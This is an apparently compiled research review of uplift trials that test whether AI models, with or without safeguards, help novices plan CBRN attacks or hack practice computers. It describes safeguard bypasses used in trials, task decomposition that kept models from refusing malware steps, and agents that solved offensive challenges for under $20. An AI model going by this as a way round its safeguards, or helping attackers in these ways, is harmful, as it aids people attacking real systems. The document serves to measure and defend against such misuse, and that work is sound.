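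A trial can also have three groups without measuring the safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One group planned without the model, another used it from the start, and a third used it only to revise a finished plan. The researchers could therefore separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. They confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

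*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends a different set of three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition can show whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answers. Adding it to a malware trial would be useful because an agent may be able to carry out much of an attack by itself.

### Anthropic's trials with three groups

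Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reports an early trial, from 2024, that separated the effect of the model from the effect of its safeguards. It compared people who answered harmful biology questions using internet search alone, Claude 3 with its safeguards, or Claude 3 without them. The group without safeguards was slightly more accurate than the search-only group and took less time. The group with safeguards did no better than the search-only group on either measure.

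The safeguards therefore seem to have prevented what little uplift there was. Anthropic had decided in advance that a 25% increase in accuracy would trigger a closer review, and the model stayed below that level. The model card gives neither the number of participants nor their scores, so "no change" could mean that the safeguards worked or that the trial was too small to detect a difference. The trial didn't involve malware, and it is more useful as an example of how to design such a trial than as evidence about safeguards.

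Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a later trial in which 24 people with technical backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours writing plans to acquire a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had the helpful-only model, and eight had the safeguarded model and a known way around its safeguards. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The helpful-only group scored significantly higher than the other two groups, whose scores were similar.

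The safeguarded group scored low even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems. This suggests that this method of bypassing the safeguards badly degraded the model's help. But AISI found that systems whose safeguards it had broken lost little accuracy, and Anthropic warns against assuming that its own result applies to other methods. With eight people in each group, the trial could also have missed a moderate uplift.

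Few developers had published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

### Designing a trial

Two biology studies from February 2026 show how much an uplift trial's result depends on its design. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems they could solve on a computer. Both compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet.

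The choice of participants determines whose uplift the trial measures. Gupta and colleagues defined "novice" by setting a maximum level of knowledge for each kind of weapon, and a minimum for every kind except nuclear weapons. For chemical weapons, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have finished a degree in it. A malware trial could set similar limits on programming experience. A result for people who have never programmed would not reliably predict what a software engineer could do with the same model.

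*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user, partly because even a modest gain could matter more for a state team with specialists and advanced equipment. This requires more participants, since each kind needs its own comparison.

The control group should have the same resources as an attacker without the model, usually the ordinary internet. This has become harder to arrange because search engines now include AI answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in their control group still reported occasionally using AI. Excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

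More cheating could seriously distort a result. In the earlier example, suppose a fifth of the control group secretly used an unprotected model that gave them a 25% success rate. The control group's rate would rise from 5% to 9%, so the safeguarded group's 8% would look worse than having no AI. The estimate of uplift prevented would stay at 17 points, because it compares the two groups that were meant to have the model.

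Pay affects cheating and effort. Most people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage with no reward for good answers. They therefore had little reason to cheat, but also less reason to persist than an attacker would. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that incentives can change performance dramatically. It also notes that participants who know one another may share information, so the control group can get AI help indirectly.

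People who don't know how to use a model well may get little from it. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of general AI training before assigning them to groups. Participants still varied greatly in how much they used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. More training might have increased the uplift, though heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task on which the researchers checked this.

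A time limit can also hide uplift if it is so short that almost everyone fails, because even a helpful model will then make little difference to completion rates. A patient attacker might have months, while Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and most people still didn't finish.

Researchers can also accidentally remove the uplift when they write the task. For one task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the scientific paper that documented the method. The AI group averaged 53.4% and the control group 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suspect that the paper already contained the solution to the part where AI would have helped most. A malware trial could have the same problem if it gave everyone a guide to the software they had to attack.

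Researchers can measure how many people complete the whole task, how many steps they finish or how long they take. Completion is the outcome closest to harm, since an attacker who fails at the last step may do no damage. Counting steps can reveal help that the completion rate misses. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also recommends recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage, so that researchers can see how the model changes people's work. Speed matters most for skilled attackers who would succeed anyway, because saving time would let them attack more targets.

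Researchers must also decide whether to keep the same model throughout the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favours fixing the version so that it is clear what the trial tested. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as companies released them. GPT-5 arrived about six weeks into the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. Adding models is more realistic, but the result is an average over several models and is weak evidence about the newest one.

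To measure pₛ, a trial should use the product with all its safeguards, including account bans. Otherwise it will understate how much the safeguards prevent.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial has to be large enough to distinguish uplift from luck. Its power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, which means they accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

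n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference makes the required group about four times as large if the rest of the formula stays about the same.

| Success rates to distinguish | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | About 50 |
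| 8% and 25% | About 70 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 5% and 8% | About 1,060 |
| 5% and 6% | About 8,150 |

In the example with success rates of 5%, 8% and 25%, a trial with 78 people per group would probably show that the safeguards prevent some uplift, because distinguishing 8% from 25% takes only about 70 per group. But it would provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguards are sufficient, because testing whether the public product gives any uplift means distinguishing 5% from 8%, which takes more than 1,000 people per group.

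With 78 people per group and a control rate of 5%, a trial can reliably detect a rise only if the success rate reaches about 19%. If the model doubled the rate to 10%, the trial would have only about a 22% chance of detecting it, so a finding of "no significant uplift" doesn't rule out that the model makes attackers twice as likely to succeed.

A small rise in attackers' success rate can matter when many people try. If 100,000 would-be attackers used a model that raised their success rate from 5% to 6%, 1,000 more attacks would succeed. Detecting that rise would take more than 16,000 participants split between two groups, far more than in any trial described here. Researchers should therefore report the range of effects that their data cannot rule out, as well as whether the difference was statistically significant.

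*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. Under that rule, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 730 people per group instead of 430. The stricter rule would reduce false alarms, but a developer that adopted it without recruiting more people would miss real uplift more often, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

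A trial can use fewer participants if it grades written plans instead of recording only success or failure, because a grade gives more information. This is one reason Anthropic could find a significant difference with groups of eight. But a higher grade for a written plan doesn't prove that more people could carry it out.

### How the outcome shaped two findings

Hong and colleagues' main outcome was completion of three laboratory tasks that model the core steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant, and the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI raising it to about 2.6 times the rate without AI.

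The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, so they thought about 75 people per group would be enough. Because the tasks proved harder, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

Other outcomes from the same trial look more favourable to AI. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed significance, and the group succeeded about six days earlier. A larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A combined analysis of all five tasks, which the researchers devised after seeing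 the low completion rates, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

AI probably gave these novices modest help, but seldom enough for them to finish. Readers might conclude that AI didn't help if they saw only the main result, or that it clearly did if they saw only the step counts. Researchers should choose their main outcome before the trial starts, as Hong and colleagues did, so that they can't later pick whichever result looks most interesting.

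Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers and found a much larger effect. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the share of successes divided by the share of failures, so 5% accuracy means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which is an accuracy of about 18%. This is consistent with the researchers' estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI.

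This is still a large uplift, though part of the result comes from only ten participants, who answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that people who learned to use the models well could have gained more.

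The two studies' results are compatible because a novice can find the right answer on a screen and still contaminate a dish of cells. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. The studies also differed in their participants and tasks, so the outcome each measured is not the only reason their results differ. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory work.

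Malware resembles the computer-based tasks in that an attacker can type or paste a model's answer straight into a computer, so the laboratory result is weak reassurance about cyberattacks. But a correct answer to a question about malware is much less than a successful attack, so a cyber trial should measure whether participants complete the tasks as well as whether their answers are accurate.

### What the biology studies can say about safeguards

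Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous uses of AI in biology.

The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that several leading models of mid-2025, with their safeguards in place, gave novices substantial help with difficult dual-use questions. A participant who didn't mention a problem may have had one, and many of the questions may have been ones that developers intended their models to answer. The study also had no helpful-only group, so it can't show how much better the novices would have done without safeguards.

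Zhang and colleagues also suggest that refusals may deter attackers less than plausible but wrong answers. Users who are refused know to look elsewhere, but they may waste time on a wrong answer. The study didn't compare the two, so this remains a hypothesis. Deliberately wrong answers would also harm defenders who asked the same questions, probably more than a refusal would.

Hong and colleagues' trial provides even less evidence about safeguards, because the models ran without safety classifiers. They presumably kept any refusal training from their developers, so the AI group's success rate doesn't show how people would do with the full public product or with a truly helpful-only model.

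### The value and cost of uplift trials

Uplift is a closer measure of harm than a refusal rate or a red-team result, because answers that people can't use don't raise the success rate. The trial also counts a success when someone finishes an attack with the help of many answers that would each look harmless to an evaluator. The control group accounts for help from a search engine but not from other available models, which matters for marginal risk.

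Participants' impressions of whether AI helps are a poor substitute for a control group. During Hong and colleagues' trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Surveying either group alone would therefore have been misleading.

But trials take a lot of participants' time. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. A cyber trial would not need a laboratory, but three groups of 430 people working for 16 hours each would still take more than 20,000 hours.

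Researchers can't ethically recruit criminals and watch them attack real companies, so they rely on volunteers and substitute tasks. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant the life history and motives of a fictional attacker. Hong and colleagues left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. These limits protect the public but make it harder to estimate how a real attacker would do. A malware trial has the further problem that it would give hundreds of people practice at breaking into computers.

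Outsiders also need a developer's cooperation to test a proprietary helpful-only model, which would be dangerous to release widely. The developer can therefore decide whether anyone measures the uplift its safeguards prevent. Governments that want independent evidence on safeguards may need to secure access to such models for trusted evaluators.

Trials also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the results of wet-lab research "ambiguous", partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends. A finding of little uplift may no longer hold after the next release, but a finding of large uplift from a helpful-only model should remain relevant for longer, since the developer's next model is unlikely to be less capable.

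## What the cyber uplift trials have found

Most of the evidence on whether AI helps people attack computers comes from three trials. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) gave Meta employees a chatbot to help them break into practice computers. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave novices code that language models had written ("script kiddie" is slang for an attacker with little skill who relies on other people's tools). Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the three at RAND for AISI and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

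| Trial | Participants | Help from AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 31 security experts and 31 other technical staff | Llama 3 405B as a chatbot, without filters | The same people an hour earlier, with a search engine |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Code written by models from mid-2025 | Internet only |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people at different skill levels | Leading chatbots of 2025 | A separate group without AI |

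None of the trials compared a safeguarded model with a helpful-only one, so none can measure how much uplift the safeguards prevented.

### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Wan and colleagues recruited 62 employees. Half had experience of professional or competitive hacking. The other half, whom the researchers called novices, could use a Linux terminal but were not security specialists. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice computer with the help of a search engine, then an hour attacking another with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The practice computers came from Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking challenges. An attack had four phases: scanning the target, finding a weakness, breaking in and taking full control.

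The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a rise of 22%. Where they reached the same point in both hours, they took about nine minutes less per phase with the model. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model and saved less than two minutes per phase.

Neither group's completion rate changed significantly (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). If the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the novices' about a third of the time. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their trial could detect only large effects.

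No novice finished all four phases in either hour. The novices completed about one phase on average, so the trial mostly tested whether the model helped them begin an attack. It provides very little evidence about how much the model would help a novice who had already broken in.

The model was also available only in the second hour. Participants may have done better with it because they had just practised, or worse because some sessions overran and they had meetings to attend. Wan and colleagues varied which computer people attacked first, but this corrects only for a difference in difficulty between the computers. A crossover design would have dealt with the problem by giving half the participants the model in the first hour. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of whether AI helps people repair software flaws, uses a balanced crossover.

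Participants' opinions were a poor guide to their results. Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, as did 17 of the 31 experts. But the correlations between people's opinions and how much time they saved were all very weak (below 0.2).

Refusals probably don't explain the small effect, because participants used an unmoderated version of Llama 3. This was the right version to test, because the model is open-weight.

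### Refusals and uplift on the same tasks

Che and colleagues measured refusals, code quality and uplift on the same eight tasks. They chose tasks that a low-skilled attacker might try, divided each into smaller steps and had experts check that the steps were feasible. They tested ten models from four families.

The models rarely refused requests for a single step, even though they recognized safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most wrote functionally complete code. The code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini was the closest to being ready to use.

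In the trial with people, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, either with model-written code or with only the internet. They got 0.88 steps further on average with the code, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The true effect could be anywhere from close to nothing to nearly two steps.

Che and colleagues also calculated an effect for each task separately, then combined the eight results to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen participant with code would get further than one without it. That probability would be 0.5 if the code made no difference. The estimate was 0.59, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.72, so it was not significantly different from 0.5. They suggest that eight tasks were too few for this method.

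Participants with code completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. If the code had no effect and the tasks were independent, one group or the other would do better on at least seven of them about 7% of the time. The code probably helped, but the evidence is not strong.

Weaker participants seem to have gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may be regression to the mean. If Che and colleagues ranked people by their results without code, some of those ranked low would have been unlucky, and would probably have done better on their next task anyway.

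The safeguards failed almost completely on these tasks if judged only by refusals. The trial suggests that this failure helped the average novice complete slightly less than one extra step. That could still matter a great deal if the extra step completes the attack, but the average doesn't show how often that happened.

The participants received code that models had already written, so the trial didn't test whether they could get it themselves. Novices who had to write their own requests might have received worse code, or got further by asking the model to fix whatever didn't work.

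### RAND's randomized trial

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026. They gave half of the 157 participants access to AI and put the rest in control groups without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three complete attack chains, with challenges that involved networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

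AI access generally made no significant difference to how many people completed the chains. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provide little evidence about uplift.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more.

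A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect of 18 points. If half of the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them. Suppose 20% of novices completed the chain without AI and 38% completed it with AI. The margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points, so the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to almost 40 points. If the true uplift was 18 points, the trial would have had only about a 43% chance of finding a significant result. The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of two estimates.

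AI helped the novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. This kind of help is hard for a safeguard to block because a beginner probably asks what a command does or how a network is organized, as do many students and system administrators. Refusals would be more practical later in the attack, where requests are more specific, but few participants got that far.

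Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either. The figures also cover only people who finished, and AI may have helped some slower participants finish who would otherwise have given up. If so, the figures understate how much time AI saved.

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Of these, 40% (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that the refusals made participants less efficient.

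Without a helpful-only group, the trial can't show whether these refusals kept uplift low. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who met none would not settle the question. People who get further into an attack have more chances to ask for things a model refuses, so the participants who did better might also have met more refusals.

RAND's refusal results differ from those of Che and colleagues, who found that models rarely refused. The most likely reason is that Che and colleagues divided the tasks into steps in advance, while RAND's participants worked through the challenges in their own words. A novice who doesn't know the steps may ask for the whole attack at once.

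### When an agent does the work

RAND later repeated the challenges without participants, giving them instead to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the total cost was under $20. The prompts were straightforward and contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. A person had to step in only when a process stopped responding.

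In the original trial, people with up to eight hours and help from chatbots almost never solved the harder challenges. The new result is consistent with this finding. Chatbots in 2025 may have given novices little uplift on complete attacks, as Aguirre and colleagues found, but a novice in 2026 could give the whole job to an agent.

RAND changed both the models and how they were used, so its results can't separate the two effects, though both probably mattered. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) tested three Claude models with four agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. Results varied widely between frameworks with strong models but were similarly poor with weaker ones. A good framework therefore helped only when the model was capable enough to use it.

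Agents based on older models had done much worse. In 2024, Wan and colleagues ran Llama 3 as an agent 85 times against a practice Windows server. The agent found open services easily but failed every time it tried to exploit a flaw. At the time, an evaluator could reasonably have worried more about a person using a chatbot than about an agent, because people were still better at choosing what to do next.

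A trial of chatbots measures both how good the advice is and how well people follow it. With an agent, people have much less advice to follow, so the uplift depends mostly on how many of them can get the agent running and how often it succeeds. If 60% of novices could install and start an agent that succeeded 90% of the time, 54% of them would complete the attack, and their own knowledge of hacking would hardly affect the result.

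Chatbot trials are now weak evidence about the most an attacker could gain, even when they use the latest models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends also testing the model alone, which would reveal the problem early. If the model does much better alone than people do with its advice, the trial measures how well people use a chatbot more than how dangerous the model is.

Sperisen and colleagues did not run a new trial with people, but they conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out such attacks. This is plausible but goes further than their test, because the researchers knew what a finished challenge looked like and could tell when a process had stalled. A novice might not notice that the agent had stopped, or might never manage to install it. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installation may put some people off, but expect this barrier to fall quickly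 because chatbots can help with it.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) comes closer to testing a novice with an agent. For almost a year, it followed one novice who used an open-source hacking agent to try to match the results of 29 people from an earlier competition. But one person can't represent novices in general, and any improvement might have come from practice rather than the agent.

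The missing trial could be small. If 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 54% with an agent, the formula given earlier would require about ten people per group. Researchers should recruit more, because the formula is unreliable for such small groups, but they would not need hundreds. They could also include a group with a helpful-only agent to measure how much uplift the safeguards prevent.

RAND's result may also overstate how much the agent would help a criminal. Security students and professionals often use practice challenges, so a model may help with one but refuse a similar attack on a real company. The targets also had no defenders who could notice an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues recommend including active defenders in future tests, although this would make the tests much more expensive and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

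In one case, a model saved time and money by using the progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning that agents could exploit systems that a company has not fully repaired after an earlier attack. It is also a flaw in the test, because the earlier progress made the target easier to attack. Evaluators should reset the target before each run.

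### What hacking competitions add

Hacking competitions also provide evidence on how people work with AI. They attract far more participants than trials do, and their challenges are harder and more varied. Their main weakness is that competitors usually choose whether to use AI.

Tang and colleagues studied a 24-hour competition at a university, with 17 challenges written for the event. Of the 95 competitors, 41 took part in the study and had access to an AI assistant. More than half of these 41 rated themselves as having little or no expertise in the subjects the competition covered.

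The researchers read 2,299 chat messages and concluded that the competitors often limited how well the models performed. Many had planned to work with the assistant but handed it whole challenges as the pressure grew. Experienced people gave it technical details and got better results. Novices often wrote vague requests, then repeated them, hoping for a better answer.

Tang and colleagues also ran agents on the same challenges, using twelve combinations of framework and model. The best scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have placed it second, and cost $96.32 to run. Someone who picked a combination at random would probably have scored lower, but an attacker could read the study and choose the best one.

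With a chatbot, the user has to describe the situation, try the suggestion and report what happened, and a novice may do each of these badly. An agent runs the commands and reads the results itself. This difference helps explain why RAND's participants struggled with challenges that an agent could later solve.

Some competitors with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience earned competitive scores, while people with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. Although the groups were small and participants rated their own expertise, future trials should record how well participants use AI as well as how much they know about security, because a novice who uses coding agents every day may gain far more than one who has never tried them.

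Several competitors named refusals as the most frustrating part of using the assistant. Tang and colleagues report that the agents did not have the same problem, and suggest that some participants may have misunderstood why an answer failed. The agents' requests may also have looked more like ordinary technical work. Either way, refusals in chat may be a poor guide to how often the safeguards would stop an agent.

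The study can't measure uplift, since all 41 participants had the assistant. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports results from a much larger competition, NeuroGrid, which ran for three days in November 2025. At least one of its 36 challenges was attempted by 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the teams with agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

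Hack The Box advertises that teams with agents had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams, a larger advantage than the underlying rates show. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with agents solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. When teams that solved nothing are included, the rates are roughly 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. The remaining difference is probably due to how Hack The Box averaged the results. It calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, so a challenge that very few human-only teams solved could raise the result considerably.

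Even the smaller ratios may not represent uplift. Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to use AI, although it calls the event a controlled comparison. Teams that set up an agent may have been more skilled or committed, on average, than the human-only teams, more than half of which solved nothing. The company also sells training in cybersecurity and AI, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that staff need both.

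Accounts of the event differ on whether AI made teams faster. Hack The Box states that, among teams that solved something, those with agents were 43% faster by median time. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that teams with agents were marginally slower on average. These figures could both be right if a few very slow teams with agents raised the average time, but neither is strong evidence. The accounts agree that the best teams with agents were several times as fast as the best human-only teams.

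The strongest human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the strongest team with an agent solved 32. AI compared more favorably with people in Hack The Box's smaller event in April 2025, where five of eight teams of AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges, according to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*. The difficulty of the challenges can therefore determine whether AI appears better or worse than people.

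ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) reports that 68% of the top 25 teams in that year's benchmark had an AI agent, although agents made up only 2.7% of registered accounts. The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from three in 2025 to 15 in 2026, even though there were more challenges. Hack The Box warns that this doesn't show that AI caused the improvement, since teams may also have prepared better or become more familiar with the platform.

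### Where the results agree and how long they last

The trials all found that chatbots up to mid-2025 gave novices modest help at most and seldom got them through a whole attack. The trials used different participants, models and tasks, so their shared finding is more convincing than any single result. The finding doesn't extend to agents, because RAND's follow-up and the university competition both found that an agent could do much better than most people using a chatbot.

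Less skilled people also appear to gain more than skilled ones. This was true in all three trials and at NeuroGrid, where the advantage of teams with agents fell from 3.2 times among all active teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%. But strong teams have less room to improve their solve rate, since a team that already solves 80% of the challenges can't raise its rate by more than a quarter. When Hack The Box measured speed, which has no such limit, the best teams gained the most. AI may therefore help novices do things they couldn't do before and help experts work faster.

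A finding of little uplift can go out of date within months. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and Sperisen and colleagues describe AI capabilities as of April. When RAND published the trial in May, it was already a poor guide to what a novice could do with the best available tools. Models have kept improving since the follow-up. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found steady gains across models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated network with no deliberately planted route in.

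A model's result can also change after its release. Wan and colleagues note that Naptime, a framework that gives models better tools, improved scores on the previous version of their benchmark by up to 20 times. Attackers can still download Llama 3 and use it with software that didn't exist when Meta ran its trial.

How quickly a result becomes outdated depends partly on why participants failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts from Hong and colleagues' biology trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models were more accurate. A better model may prevent failures caused by bad advice, but it would not fix a lack of manual skill. Attacks on computers require almost no manual skill, so a finding of little uplift in cybersecurity probably becomes outdated faster than one in laboratory biology.

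Developers can check whether an old trial still applies by having each new model attempt the trial's tasks as an agent. This cost RAND less than $20, while the original trial would have taken participants more than 1,200 hours in total if each had used the full eight hours. If the agent succeeds where people with a chatbot failed, the developer can no longer rely on the old result and should run a new trial. If the agent fails, the old result is more likely to hold, although a person working with the agent might still succeed.

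A finding of high uplift can also go out of date if the trial tested a product with safeguards. If Anthropic changed Claude Code's filters to refuse RAND's challenges, the measured uplift would fall even if the model was just as capable. A trial report should therefore give the date and version of both the model and its safeguards, and developers should repeat the test after a major change to either.

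## From test results to harm in the world

An uplift trial can show that a model helps volunteers attack practice computers. The model adds to harm in the world only if real attackers use it and it helps with a step that was holding them back. How much harm it adds then depends on how many targets they reach and how defenders respond.

A model's ability can be useful to attackers but make little visible difference to the number of attacks. For example, language models can fluently and cheaply write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore looked for a rise in phishing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre detected no notable increase in reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, after which the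 numbers stayed fairly stable. It attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away web domains.

The availability of free domains may have limited phishing more than the time it took to write the emails. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools, or researchers may have measured the wrong skill. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case fluent writing would be of little use to them. These figures end in 2024 and count attacks, so they don't rule out that AI made each email more effective.

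### A framework for judging risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda adapt the usual three steps of a risk assessment: identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur, and estimate its consequences. In their framework, a hazard is a specific way of misusing a model, such as asking a chatbot technical questions during an attack.

How often attacks happen depends partly on how reliably the model does the task, and benchmarks can estimate that. It also depends on whether attackers would want to use the model. They are more likely to if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The consequences of the attacks depend on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it allows more people to become attackers.

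The two researchers applied this framework to the chat assistants of 2024. In their earlier experiment, the models answered about 90% of neutrally worded requests and gave correct answers to about half. These results covered only one of the framework's factors, reliability. Most of the other factors looked less worrying, so the researchers judged the overall risk to be moderate.

| Factor | Chat assistants of 2024, as judged by Lukošiūtė and Swanda | Agents of 2026 |
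|---|---|---|
| Cost | No large reduction | Under $20 for all of RAND's practice challenges |
| Scale | Modestly faster work | One person can run several agents at once |
| Skill required | Faster learning, but not enough for a complete novice to finish an attack | Simple prompts were enough on practice targets |
| Avoiding detection | No change expected | Still uncertain, since most test networks have no active defenders |
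| Likely users | A wide range, including state groups | Probably the same range |
| New kinds of attack | None, only faster use of known techniques | Some models find previously unknown flaws |
| Number of attackers | Little change | Could grow if novices can run the agents |

The judgement of moderate risk was reasonable for a chatbot that was right half the time, but it doesn't carry over to agents, which do better on at least four of the seven factors. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that the risk would rise considerably if someone released open-source tools that automated the work of a ransomware attack after the break-in. They also noted that agents in early 2025 took great skill to set up, and that attackers might adopt them more widely once setup became easier.

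The evidence on agents comes almost entirely from tests. It shows that agents would be attractive to attackers, but not how many attackers use them or how often those attacks succeed against a defended company. The framework also has no rule for combining its factors, so two careful people could fill in the table the same way and still disagree about whether the risk was moderate or high.

### Capability tests as an early warning

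One objection to this approach is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. An ability that attackers have no use for today may become practical after a small change in technology, so evaluators should test widely and treat rising scores as an early warning.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete and probably omits important factors, but they argue that researchers have limited time and must set priorities, especially if they also want to build defences. They think this objection challenges how they choose priorities, but not the principle that research should follow real risks. They point to adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a computer misidentifies them. Researchers wrote thousands of papers on these over a decade, but the two found no documented case of an attacker using the papers' mathematical methods to cause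 harm in a working system.

Events since 2025 support the objection somewhat more than the reply to it suggests. Simulated attacks that agents consistently failed in 2024 were poor evidence of immediate danger, but repeating them showed how quickly agents were improving. Broad automated tests are also cheap enough to run on every model, so evaluators can use them to find which abilities are rising and reserve the slower work of assessing adoption and consequences for those abilities.

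### How AI changes the cost of an attack

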